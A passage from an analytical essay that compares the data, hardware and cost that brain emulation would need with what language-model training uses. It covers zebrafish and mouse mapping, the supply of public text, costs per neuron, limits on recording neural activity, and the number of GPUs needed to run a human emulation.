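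### Fish: recording nearly the whole brain

The larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent head, so researchers can film most of its brain at once. ZAPBench, a public benchmark released in 2025, contains about two hours of calcium imaging from more than 70,000 neurons in one fish. The fish could move its tail but not its head while a screen showed it patterns such as moving stripes and flashes. Models are trained on part of the recording and tested on how well they predict the rest. The fish saw nine kinds of visual task, one of which is used only for testing.

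This is the best available test of held-out activity, because everyone uses the same data and the reserved task checks whether a model works on something new. Current models predict activity reasonably well one step ahead, but much less well over longer periods. One model, which works directly on the video instead of on separate neurons, did better than the others when given only a short stretch of past activity, but had no clear advantage with a longer one. Training it on two other fish first didn't help.

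The benchmark uses recordings made at about one frame per second, roughly a hundredth of the rate needed for the fastest neurons, so a model could score perfectly and still predict individual spikes incorrectly. The benchmark also includes no experiments in which researchers switch neurons on or off. The models have no wiring diagram, so none of them is a candidate emulation.

With the wiring diagram of the same fish, modellers could give one model the real wiring and another a scrambled version, and see whether the first predicts activity better. In September 2025, proofreading was still under way, and Zanichelli and colleagues expected the diagram in about a year. In September 2026, Leong described fish as one of Google's future targets, so the finished diagram had probably not appeared by then. Automatic tracing of an earlier scan, from another larva, is complete, but proofreading it may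 take several more years.

A smaller study gives some reason for optimism. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in one fish's brainstem and used that wiring to build a very simple model of the circuit that holds the eyes steady. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. Another project, simZFish, has a simulated body and a robot that holds its position in moving water by sight. But it represents whole populations of neurons as single units and has no connectome, so we can learn little about emulation from its success.

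### Mouse: a fraction of a brain

No one has a whole-brain model of the mouse that could be put through these tests. The largest dense map, from the MICrONS project, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, or about 0.2% of the brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of those neurons. The project also recorded activity in the same tissue in the living mouse, so researchers can compare structure and function directly. But many of the inputs to these neurons come from outside the mapped volume, so anyone modelling it has to make them up. Teams are now working towards volumes of 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain.

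Mineault notes that flies have very similar brains and that their wiring largely determines what their circuits do, whereas much of the function of the mammalian cortex comes from learning. This is a reason to doubt Wissner-Gross's claim that after the fly, the mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind". A fly model can feed and groom correctly without plasticity, but a mouse model without it would lack much of what makes a mouse's behaviour worth emulating. Current models have made less progress on learning than on any of the other tests.

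### Results so far

None of these systems has everything on the list for a minimal brain emulation. "Not shown" means that no published result would count as a pass.

| System | Held-out activity | Perturbation | Behaviour in a body | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm | Not shown | Not shown | Partly: crawls, without sensory feedback | Not shown |
| BAAIWorm | Not shown: fitted to recordings | Not shown: tried only inside the model | Partly: zigzags towards a chemical | Not shown |
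| Fly brain model (Shiu and colleagues) | Partly: predicts which neurons respond to taste and touch | Mostly passed, for feeding and grooming | Not applicable: no body | No plasticity |
| Fly visual model (Lappalainen and colleagues) | Passed, for motion vision | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Eon's fly | Nothing beyond the published models | Nothing beyond the published models | Partly: feeds and grooms, but a trained controller does the walking | No plasticity |
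| *Doom* fly | Not shown | Not shown | Failed: the player doesn't survive | Not shown: an earlier version failed |
| ZAPBench models (zebrafish) | Partly: good over short periods | Not applicable: no such data | Not applicable: no body | Not shown |
| Zebrafish eye-position model | Passed, for one property of one circuit | Not shown | Not applicable: no body | Not shown |
| Mouse | No whole-brain model to test | No whole-brain model to test | No whole-brain model to test | No whole-brain model to test |

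## Estimating the data each route needs

Missing measurements explain most of the gaps in today's worm and fly models, and emulating a mouse or human brain would require far more measurements. Machine learning started with a huge supply of existing text, though developers may use it up within a few years. For either route, the shortfall is the data needed minus the data available, and the cost of filling it is the shortfall times the price of producing each additional unit of data. Machine learning data is counted in tokens, and emulation data is counted in neurons traced, samples of activity recorded and changes in synapses measured.

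### How much public text exists

In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text and expected developers to have used all of it by 2024. In a later Epoch paper, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) raised the estimate of public text to about 300 trillion tokens. They thought developers would most likely exhaust it in 2028, with an 80% chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032.

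The newer estimate starts from the number of web pages in Google's index, the average plain text on a page and the number of tokens per byte of text:

$$(2.5 \times 10^{11}) \times 7{,}000 \times 0.25 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{14}$$

That is 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues combined ranges instead of single values and got 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages.

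They then adjusted for quality and repetition. Much web text is useless for training, and they think that after removing duplicates, developers can keep only 10 to 40% of it without hurting the model. But a model can train on the same text several times. Each pass helps less than the one before, so they treat repetition as equivalent to two to five times as much text. With 20% kept and a factor of three for repetition, 510 trillion becomes about 306 trillion, close to their published figure.

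The index leaves out text behind logins. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web holds about 3,100 trillion tokens, based on how much text internet users upload each year. They doubt that developers will use private messages on a large scale, because of legal problems and because competing companies each control some of the messages.

### What current models use

Epoch AI finds that training datasets for language models have grown 3.7-fold per year, but the datasets that developers disclose have recently grown much more slowly. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. At 3.7-fold per year, the largest models of April 2026 would have used about 205 trillion, but DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, and Xiaomi trained its flagship on 27 trillion, according to *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*. The highest figure for a 2026 model is 48 trillion, for a smaller Xiaomi model, but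 it comes from a news site's article, MobileMasr's *Xiaomi Launches MiMo-V2.5* (2026). Even that would mean growth of only 1.8-fold per year since Llama 3.

These token counts are rough. Epoch AI lists 30 trillion tokens each for Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, while Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists about 40 trillion for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, more than four times the count for any other model in its table. That figure is probably an estimate based on the model's training compute, so it shouldn't count as disclosed.

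DeepSeek doesn't seem to have been running out of text. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, its corpus held more than 32 trillion tokens, so V4-Pro's training run of 33 trillion can't have repeated much of it. A developer in that position would presumably repeat more. DeepSeek did broaden its search, collecting text in more languages and giving priority to long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports. The filtered stock is about 100 trillion tokens without repetition, about three times the size of V4-Pro's run.

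The strongest closed models are harder to judge, because their developers rarely say how much text they used. It is possible to estimate this from training compute. If a developer uses $r$ tokens per parameter, then $N = D/r$, and the rule $C \approx 6ND$ gives

$$D \approx \sqrt{\frac{rC}{6}}$$

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If all of that compute had gone into pre-training, the run would have used about 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 240 trillion, most of the effective stock, at V4-Pro's ratio of about 670. Grok 4 probably used fewer than 240 trillion, since some of the compute must have gone into reinforcement learning. Newer models may have used more compute than Grok 4.

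The 2022 forecast was wrong, mainly because it underestimated how good carefully filtered web text would be and how well models learn from repeated text. It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast, but one of its scenarios looks wrong. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if developers used 100 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, they would exhaust the stock by 2025. DeepSeek exceeded that ratio with V4-Flash but needed only 32 trillion tokens, because the model has just 13 billion active parameters.

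Running out of data wouldn't stop progress immediately, because developers could keep the dataset fixed and make the models bigger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could be worth as much as a 100-fold increase in compute before the gains level off, though the larger models would cost more to run.

### Substitutes for public text

**Licensed text.** Publishers and online platforms own text that crawlers can't legally or easily get. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) describes OpenAI and Google racing to secure more data. The parties to licensing deals rarely publish prices, so a cost per token would be a guess. Large companies have an advantage because they can pay and some own platforms. But licensing probably matters more for quality and legal safety than for volume, because well-filtered web text can match or beat curated collections and is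 much more plentiful.

**Synthetic text** is by far the cheapest substitute. K2-Horizon's training data included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. At the output prices listed by The Decoder, generating that many would cost $2.8 million with V4-Flash or $35 million with V4-Pro, plus the cost of prompts and discarded text. A developer with its own chips could pay less, and anyone who can run an open model can generate synthetic text. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought it had reliably helped only in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. Developers now use it far more widely, but it still works best where a program can check the answer, and a model can't supply facts it never learned.

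**Expert-written examples.** Suppliers such as Surge recruit people to write and check examples. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour and writes 1,000 tokens in that time. A million tokens would cost $100,000, and a trillion would cost $100 billion. Expert writing is therefore too expensive to replace web text in pre-training, but it makes sense for a few thousand examples of work that models do badly, where each example can change a model's behaviour.

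Each reinforcement-learning task needs an environment for the model to act in and a way to score the result. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* counts more than 35 companies that sell environments. Some of them hire programmers to copy websites, such as food-delivery services, for agents to practise on. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, which would come to less than $20 million. Total spending on environments could be far higher. Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year.

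It may be worth paying a lot for each task, because training on it is expensive too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts a task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens each time at $15 per million:

$$64 \times 0.5 \times \$15 = \$480$$

Using the task in five training runs brings this to $2,400, so a developer that bought a poor task to save money would waste much more on compute. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has a reason to favour high numbers. At V4-Pro's list price of $3.48, the five runs would cost about $560. The argument still holds, but it justifies a smaller budget per task.

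Developers with less money can have software generate tasks. *Kimi K2* describes a large-scale process for synthesising agent data and training in both real and synthetic environments. Reliable scoring is scarcer than tasks.

### Wiring: the cost per neuron

The simplest way to estimate the cost of reconstructing the brain's wiring is to multiply the number of neurons by the cost of reconstructing each one. The costs per neuron below come from Schons, and the totals are calculated from them.

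| Connectome | Neurons | Cost per neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worm, 1986 | 300 | $16,500 | $5 million |
| Fruit fly, recent methods | 139,255 | about $100 | $14 million |
| Mouse, proofreading alone | 70 million | about $1,000 | $70 billion |
| Mouse, target | 70 million | $10 | $700 million |
| Human, target | 86 billion | $0.01 | $860 million |

The targets are what would bring the price of a whole connectome down to roughly a billion dollars. Zanichelli and colleagues also give about $100 per neuron, but for larval zebrafish. The $1,000 figure for a mouse neuron matches 40 hours of proofreading at $25 an hour, so it is only as reliable as the 40-hour figure, which is probably too high for an average neuron.

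The cost per neuron in small animals fell 165-fold in about 38 years, halving roughly every five years. At that rate, getting from $1,000 to $10 for the mouse would take about 35 years. This is a poor forecast because it rests on a few projects in different species and ignores recent automation. But it shows that reaching the mouse target depends on the automation working, and the human target requires a further thousandfold reduction.

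#### Two estimates for the mouse

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated that mapping a whole mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, according to Schons. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years.

Schons's 2026 essay gives two different estimates, both far lower. He first writes that recent advances offer a path to the full mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Later he puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and each further one in the tens of millions, assuming that software does nearly all the proofreading.

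The higher figure is easier to defend. The Wellcome Trust's proofreading estimate is $100–300 per neuron. If PATHFINDER, Google's proofreading software, reduces human work 80-fold, proofreading falls to about $90–260 million. Adding the original imaging cost gives $290–560 million, which is at or somewhat above the low hundreds of millions. A budget of $100 million is less than the Wellcome Trust expected to spend on imaging alone, so imaging would also have to get much cheaper. That would presumably require expansion microscopy, which no one has used to map anything close to a whole mouse brain.

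Cheap proofreading would help much less with a human brain. The Wellcome Trust's imaging cost is about $3–4 per mouse neuron, which fits within the $10 target. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so at the same price per cubic millimetre, imaging alone would cost $480–720 billion, over 500 times what the target of one cent per neuron allows.

#### BRAIN CONNECTS

The largest public effort to produce this data is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. A thirtieth of a mouse brain is about 17 cubic millimetres, compared with one cubic millimetre for the MICrONS project. If neurons were spread evenly, that volume would contain about 2.3 million of them, 17 times as many as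 a whole fly brain.

The 2028 goal is a good test of the cost estimates above. If the programme can scan and proofread that volume for a few dollars per neuron, a mouse connectome for several hundred million dollars becomes believable. Scanning alone would provide little evidence about the cost of proofreading, which the Wellcome Trust expected to make up almost the entire total.

A scan also produces a huge amount of raw data for each useful fact. The Wellcome Trust expected about 500 petabytes of images from one mouse. V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens take up about 130 terabytes as plain text, or roughly 1/3,800 as much. Nearly all of the image data records the grey level of points in slices of tissue, and the wiring diagram that people extract from it is far smaller.

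### Activity: the recording gap

We can estimate how far current recordings of neural activity fall short by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of samples per second from each. Schons assumes that a complete recording needs 200 samples per second from each neuron.

| Recording | Neurons | Samples per second from each | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the 1980s | 5 | 200 | 1 × 10^3 |
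| Best optical imaging today | 1 million | 20 | 2 × 10^7 |
| Whole mouse brain | 70 million | 200 | 1.4 × 10^10 |
| Whole human brain | 86 billion | 200 | 1.7 × 10^13 |

Recordings would have to improve 700-fold for a mouse and 860,000-fold for a human. Schons's essay gives the last three totals as $10^6$, $10^9$ and $10^{12}$, each an order of magnitude too low. It also gives the improvement since the 1980s as 1,000-fold, but his own inputs give 20,000-fold. The gap for today's recordings may be larger than in the table, because Zanichelli and colleagues say a million neurons can be imaged at only 6 to 10 frames per second. At that speed, recordings would have to improve by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9 million for a human.

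A 20,000-fold improvement in 40 years means a doubling about every 2.8 years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate a 100-fold improvement since 2008, a similar pace. At that pace, recordings would reach the mouse total in around 25 years and the human total in 50 to 55, but current methods probably won't sustain it, because light can't reach most neurons in a large brain however fast the camera is.

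The totals also count all samples equally, even though successive samples from one neuron are often nearly identical and passive recording leaves many parameters undetermined however long it lasts. Schons gives 100 to 10,000 parameters for a fairly simple digital neuron. Even at the upper figure, a million neurons have $10^{10}$ parameters, and today's imaging collects that many samples in under ten minutes. Judged by sample count alone, an hour of recording would therefore seem to be plenty.

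If researchers have to infer activity in mammals from structure and molecules, as Schons expects, they need to record and scan only enough neurons to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules predict its activity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets that pair recordings with detailed scans of the same neurons as exceptionally rare. The one from a larval zebrafish has cost more than $10 million since 2019, though Schons expects later ones to be much cheaper. Any estimate of the paired data needed for a mouse or a human is a guess for now, but Schons thinks a series of progressively larger studies, probably costing tens of millions of dollars, could show how much a mammal would require.

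### Plasticity: paying per measurement

No one has a dataset from which to work out how synapses change over hours and days. A rough calculation, made with the help of an AI model and posted on an online forum in 2026, estimates how the cost of collecting one would grow. In this calculation, a measurement means growing a neuron of a known type in a dish, stimulating it in a chosen way, killing and preserving it after a chosen time, and reading out its molecules. Each measurement shows only one moment because it destroys the neuron.

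| Measurements | Estimated cost of a one-year programme |
|---|---|
| 10^4 | about $5 million |
| 10^6 | about $100 million |
| 10^7 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 10^8 | $5–10 billion |

These figures assume $30–100 per measurement for materials and microscope time, plus equipment. They could easily be wrong by a large factor, and they are less reliable than the estimates of wiring costs, which are based partly on finished projects.

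The bigger uncertainty is how many measurements researchers need. For example, 100 types of neuron, 100 patterns of stimulation, 10 chemical conditions and 10 points in time make a million combinations. Measuring each combination ten times to average out the noise brings the total to ten million, and having 1,000 types of neuron instead of 100 would bring it to a hundred million. A million or fewer might be enough if the rules are similar across cell types. But if each type's rules depend on neighbouring cells, measurements of isolated neurons in a dish may give the wrong answer, however many researchers take.

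More money also can't remove all the delay. The neurons take one to three months to mature, so researchers who find that they measured the wrong molecule have to wait for a new batch. However, researchers might need to make these measurements only once. Although wiring differs between individuals, the rules by which synapses change are probably mostly shared, so one good set could serve many emulations.

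### Data found and data made

Developers of language models paid only to copy and filter the web, because people had already written it for their own reasons. Emulation has no equivalent source of data. Nobody produces synapse-level brain scans as a by-product of other work, so researchers have to make almost every measurement themselves from tissue.

The contrast is getting weaker as developers buy more practice tasks and expert examples, which also have to be made. But people and computers can make these, and developers can find out within days or weeks whether they help by trying them in a small training run. Software can generate many of them, so better models make the next batch cheaper. Better models can also trace neurons faster, but they can't make a gel swell or a neuron mature much sooner. Neuroscientists may have to finish an expensive dataset and build a model from it before they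 learn what the dataset lacks.

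## Estimating the hardware each route needs

The two routes need hardware to train a model, scan a brain, and run the resulting model or emulation. Training and scanning happen once for each model or brain, but running the system takes hardware for as long as anyone uses it.

Building an emulation also takes computing power, because modellers have to fit its parameters to recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues don't estimate how much, because it depends too much on the model, the data and the fitting method. If fitting a human brain model meant running it thousands of times, fitting could take far more computation than running the finished emulation.

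### Computers for training

Grok 4 still seems to have the largest published estimate of training compute, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That is about 50 times the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Grok 4's predecessor, Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP.

The record may well be out of date. Grok 4 was already the largest known training run in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach $10^{27}$ FLOP before June 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold per year since 2020. If that growth continued after September 2025, the largest run of November 2026 would have used more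 than $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

Developers may have kept such a run secret, or they may have used the compute for something else. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting a lot of compute into experiments to find the best training recipe before committing to a long run. It also points out that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. So the size of the largest run is only a rough guide to who has the best model.

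#### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by the power available to their computing equipment, excluding cooling. In November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, came first with about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of these three sites could easily be wrong.

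Colossus 2 is the largest known site by computing capacity, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, where each chip is counted by its peak arithmetic speed relative to an H100. That is close to the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Huawei's site at Horinger in China has only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 averaged $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s. If Colossus 2 achieved the same speed for each H100-equivalent, it could repeat Grok 4's training in

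$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{(1.5 \times 10^6) \times (3.4 \times 10^{14})} \approx 9.8 \times 10^5 \text{ s} \approx 11 \text{ days}.$$

A nine-month training run using all of Colossus 2 would reach about $1.2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, 24 times Grok 4's training compute. Such a run is unlikely, since Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of the site.

#### What could slow the growth

Training compute has grown faster than anything it depends on. The growth rates below come from Epoch AI. Its doubling times for the largest site, seven and ten months, are converted here to yearly factors.

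| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 3.3× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× |
| Power capacity of the largest site | 2.3× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× |

Larger sites and longer runs together account for $3.3 \times 1.4 \approx 4.6$-fold growth per year, most of the 5-fold total. But Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, presumably because newer chips and methods would overtake them. It expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Growth would then fall to about 3.3-fold per year unless developers spread runs over several sites or built sites faster.

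The leading AI companies have been able to grow faster than the world's chip supply because they started with a modest share of it. Epoch AI warns that they can't keep outgrowing total production once they use most of the supply. Production is still rising fast. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, which together have the computing power of 2 million H100s, more than all of Colossus 2. Even so, Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

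**Electricity** limits the size of a single site, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Microsoft plans to have 2,263 megawatts at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2028. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that a leading training run could need more than 4,000 megawatts by 2030, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power needed to train frontier models was doubling yearly as of 2025, even though the energy efficiency of chips improves by about 40% per year.

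Memory matters more for running models than for training them. A chip that generates text must fetch the model's parameters again for every token, so it often spends longer waiting for data than calculating. Epoch AI therefore introduced an index in November 2026 that counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. On this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in FLOP/s alone grew 2.6-fold. This growth also helps emulation, since memory and communication are its main hardware problems.

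### The arithmetic of running an emulation

Nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs, so estimates of the computing power vary enormously. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 figures for a human brain ran from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing power needed for two specific designs. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and the more detailed one uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses that weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after use. Neither includes lasting plasticity, neuromodulators or glia (the brain's other cells), so even the detailed design could be too simple.

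The detailed design updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times per simulated second. In the data that accompany the report, this takes 3.45 million FLOP/s per neuron and 80,000 per synapse, or eight operations per synapse at each update. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses,

$$(8.6 \times 10^{10})(3.45 \times 10^{6}) + (1.7 \times 10^{14})(8 \times 10^{4}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP/s}.$$

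Synapses account for 98% of this, so the total depends heavily on their number. The extrapolation from synapses per neuron gave 260 to 520 trillion, which would raise the requirement to between $2.1 \times 10^{19}$ and $4.2 \times 10^{19}$.

An H100 is rated at nearly $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, but that figure is for its tensor cores, which multiply large blocks of numbers. A brain simulation consists mostly of small, scattered calculations that can't use tensor cores and would have to run on the chip's ordinary cores, which manage 67 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, the emulation would need about 209,000 H100s.

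Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that the first Colossus cluster, with 100,000 H100s, was about the right size to emulate a human brain. Counting its tensor cores, the cluster had a theoretical speed of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s, seven times what the detailed design needs. Without them, it had about half the speed needed.

### Why memory and communication bind first

Even 209,000 chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. Suppose the state of each synapse takes up 16 bytes. If the program reads all of them at every update, it has to move

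$$(1.7 \times 10^{14}) \times 16 \times 10{,}000 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{19} \text{ bytes per second}.$$

An H100 reads about $3 \times 10^{12}$ bytes per second from its memory, so this would take 9 million H100s. The chip can do about 22 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but the emulation needs only half an operation per byte. When training a language model, the chip fetches a parameter once and uses it on many tokens, which keeps the arithmetic units busy.

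The same costs per neuron and synapse give rough figures for smaller brains:

| Brain | Arithmetic (FLOP/s) | H100s for the arithmetic | H100s to store the synapses | H100s to read every synapse at each update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 4.8 × 10^12 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Mouse | 2.4 × 10^16 | 360 | 60 | 16,000 |
| Human | 1.4 × 10^19 | 209,000 | 34,000 | 9 million |

A single chip can therefore run a detailed fly brain, though perhaps at a third of real-time speed. For the mouse, whether a university could afford to run the model, or only a large AI company could, depends on which column applies.

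The gap is also getting harder to close with ordinary chips. Zanichelli and colleagues cite figures showing that peak arithmetic speed has improved about 3-fold every two years, but memory speed only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Memory capacity has lagged too. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, has about 42,400 times the arithmetic speed of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

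#### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

Most of this memory traffic is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second, so at almost every update, no spike has arrived at a given synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how much the synapse's state has decayed since the previous spike. Each of these updates takes about 100 operations. If neurons fire once a second on average, the arithmetic for synapses falls from $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ to $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s.

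The neurons still need regular updates, because the variables in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations change continuously. These updates take $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, so the total is about $3.2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, a 44-fold saving. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a saving of several orders of magnitude for this design, which seems too high, because the neuron updates alone limit the saving to about 47-fold.

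Event-driven programs also read much less memory. At 64 bytes per spike at each synapse, the traffic is about $1.1 \times 10^{16}$ bytes per second, which 3,600 H100s could handle at full memory bandwidth. Scattered reads probably reach only 10 to 30% of that bandwidth, so a realistic number is 12,000 to 36,000 H100s. This is similar to the number needed just to store the synapses, but it could be well above that if neurons fired three times a second.

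Some chips are designed to work this way. Intel's Hala Point system has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Emulating a human brain would take about 75 such systems to hold its neurons, but about 1,300 to hold its synapses. Hala Point's neurons are also much simpler than those in the detailed design.

#### Communication, and what the Fudan simulation shows

The chips also have to exchange spikes. To run at real speed in steps of 100 microseconds, they have to finish each step's calculations and messages within that time. With 20,000 H100s, the neuron equations alone would take about 11 microseconds per step. Running at five times real speed might therefore be possible, but ten times would leave no time for messages. More chips would speed up the calculations, but messages would still take time to cross the network, so a human emulation on this kind of hardware would think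 at roughly human speed.

The only real test at this scale is Fudan University's simulation of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs, described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022). The researchers wrote software to decide which neurons should share a GPU, which cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to about half. Even so, the simulation ran 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired about 7 times a second, 79 times slower at 15, and 119 times slower at 30.

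More spikes clearly slow the simulation, but extending these three results to zero firing still leaves it about 50 times slower than real time. Most of the time at 7 spikes per second must therefore go on work that doesn't depend on spikes, much of which an event-driven program is meant to avoid. The result also suggests that the researchers would have needed about 900,000 GPUs to reach real time, even if speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, which it wouldn't.

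The simulation shows that software can run a model with as many neurons as a human brain across a large cluster. But the model has only about 560 synapses per neuron, and its wiring is roughly estimated from an MRI scan. Real wiring would need more memory and might produce quite different traffic between the chips. We can therefore learn something useful about computers from the simulation, but very little about brains.

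### How many chips, and what an hour costs

With an event-driven program, the number of chips depends mainly on how much memory the synapses take. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take 2.7 petabytes. Lasting plasticity would roughly double this, because the program would also have to store each synapse's recent history. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and rents for about $2 an hour.

| Assumption | Memory | H100s | Cost per hour |
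|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting plasticity | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 | $68,000 |
| With lasting plasticity | 5.4 petabytes | 68,000 | $136,000 |
| The same, mostly stored as 16-bit numbers | 3.6 petabytes | 45,000 | $90,000 |
| The same, without the weakest 45% of synapses | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| The same, without the weakest 72% of synapses | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | $25,000 |

The forum calculation that estimated the cost of plasticity measurements also covers running costs. It gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, but its estimate of 3 to 5 petabytes for the synapses would require 37,500 to 62,500. The last three rows of the table explain the difference. The top of the range assumes 16-bit storage, and any lower figure assumes that modellers can also delete weak synapses.

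Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such deletions. Developers often remove small parameters from artificial networks without much harm, but they can test the result immediately and retrain it. In a brain, a weak synapse might store something the person learned only once, or be the starting point for later learning. Until someone tests this in a small animal, about 45,000 to 70,000 H100s is the safer estimate. It would rise by half or more if the brain has over 260 trillion synapses.

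AI companies already have this much hardware. Colossus 2 could run about 30 emulations at 45,000 H100s each, assuming its memory is in proportion to its arithmetic speed. So a lack of computers doesn't prevent human emulation today.

Price is a bigger problem, because at $90,000 an hour, an emulation running at human speed would cost about 450 times as much as a professional paid $200 an hour. Chip performance per dollar has recently improved by 49% per year. At that rate, the emulation would cost the same as the professional in about 15 years, or longer if memory continued to improve more slowly than arithmetic.

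#### A year of emulation compared with a training run

A year has about $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds. If the detailed design updates every synapse at every step, a year of one emulation takes

$$(1.4 \times 10^{19}) \times (3.15 \times 10^{7}) \approx 4.4 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP},$$

nearly as much as the entire training of Grok 4. Renting 209,000 chips for that year would cost about $3.7 billion, and this optimistically ignores the time they would spend waiting for memory. With an event-driven program, the year takes about $10^{25}$ FLOP, which is close to the pre-training of V4-Pro.

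A training run, however, produces a model that can serve millions of people, while a year of emulation produces one year of one person's thought. At one byte each, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters fit on about 20 H100s, and that single copy can answer many users at once. Copies of an emulated person would share much less memory, because each would need its own set of synapses once they began to learn different things.

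V4-Pro could write a 2,000-word memo, or about 3,000 tokens, for about one cent at list price. An emulated expert who needed three hours would cost $270,000. The expert's memo might be better, but for ordinary work it would have to be implausibly better to justify the cost.

### Why copying a brain costs more than matching it

In a 2020 report for the research funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. His central estimate was $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, about the rated speed of a single H100. The detailed emulation needs 14,000 times as much if it updates every synapse, or about 300 times as much if it uses an event-driven program.

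These estimates don't contradict each other, because Carlsmith's program can use any method to reach an answer, while an emulation has to reproduce the brain's own processes, down to the voltage in each compartment. A pocket calculator, for example, adds numbers with a tiny fraction of the operations needed to simulate someone doing mental arithmetic.

An emulation also has to include detail that may not matter. Some of a brain's activity controls breathing and posture, and some of a neuron's chemistry keeps the cell alive. Builders can leave these processes out only if they know that thought doesn't depend on them. Emulation has the advantage that nobody needs to understand how the brain produces intelligence, but without that understanding, builders need more computation.

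Carlsmith's figure doesn't mean that one H100 is enough for AGI. It leaves out the computation needed to train the software, and nobody knows whether current training methods will produce software that efficient. An H100 also has only 80 gigabytes of memory. But today's models can do useful work with very little arithmetic. V4-Pro needs about $10^{11}$ operations per token, so even at 100 tokens a second it uses about $10^{13}$ FLOP/s, a hundredth of Carlsmith's estimate.

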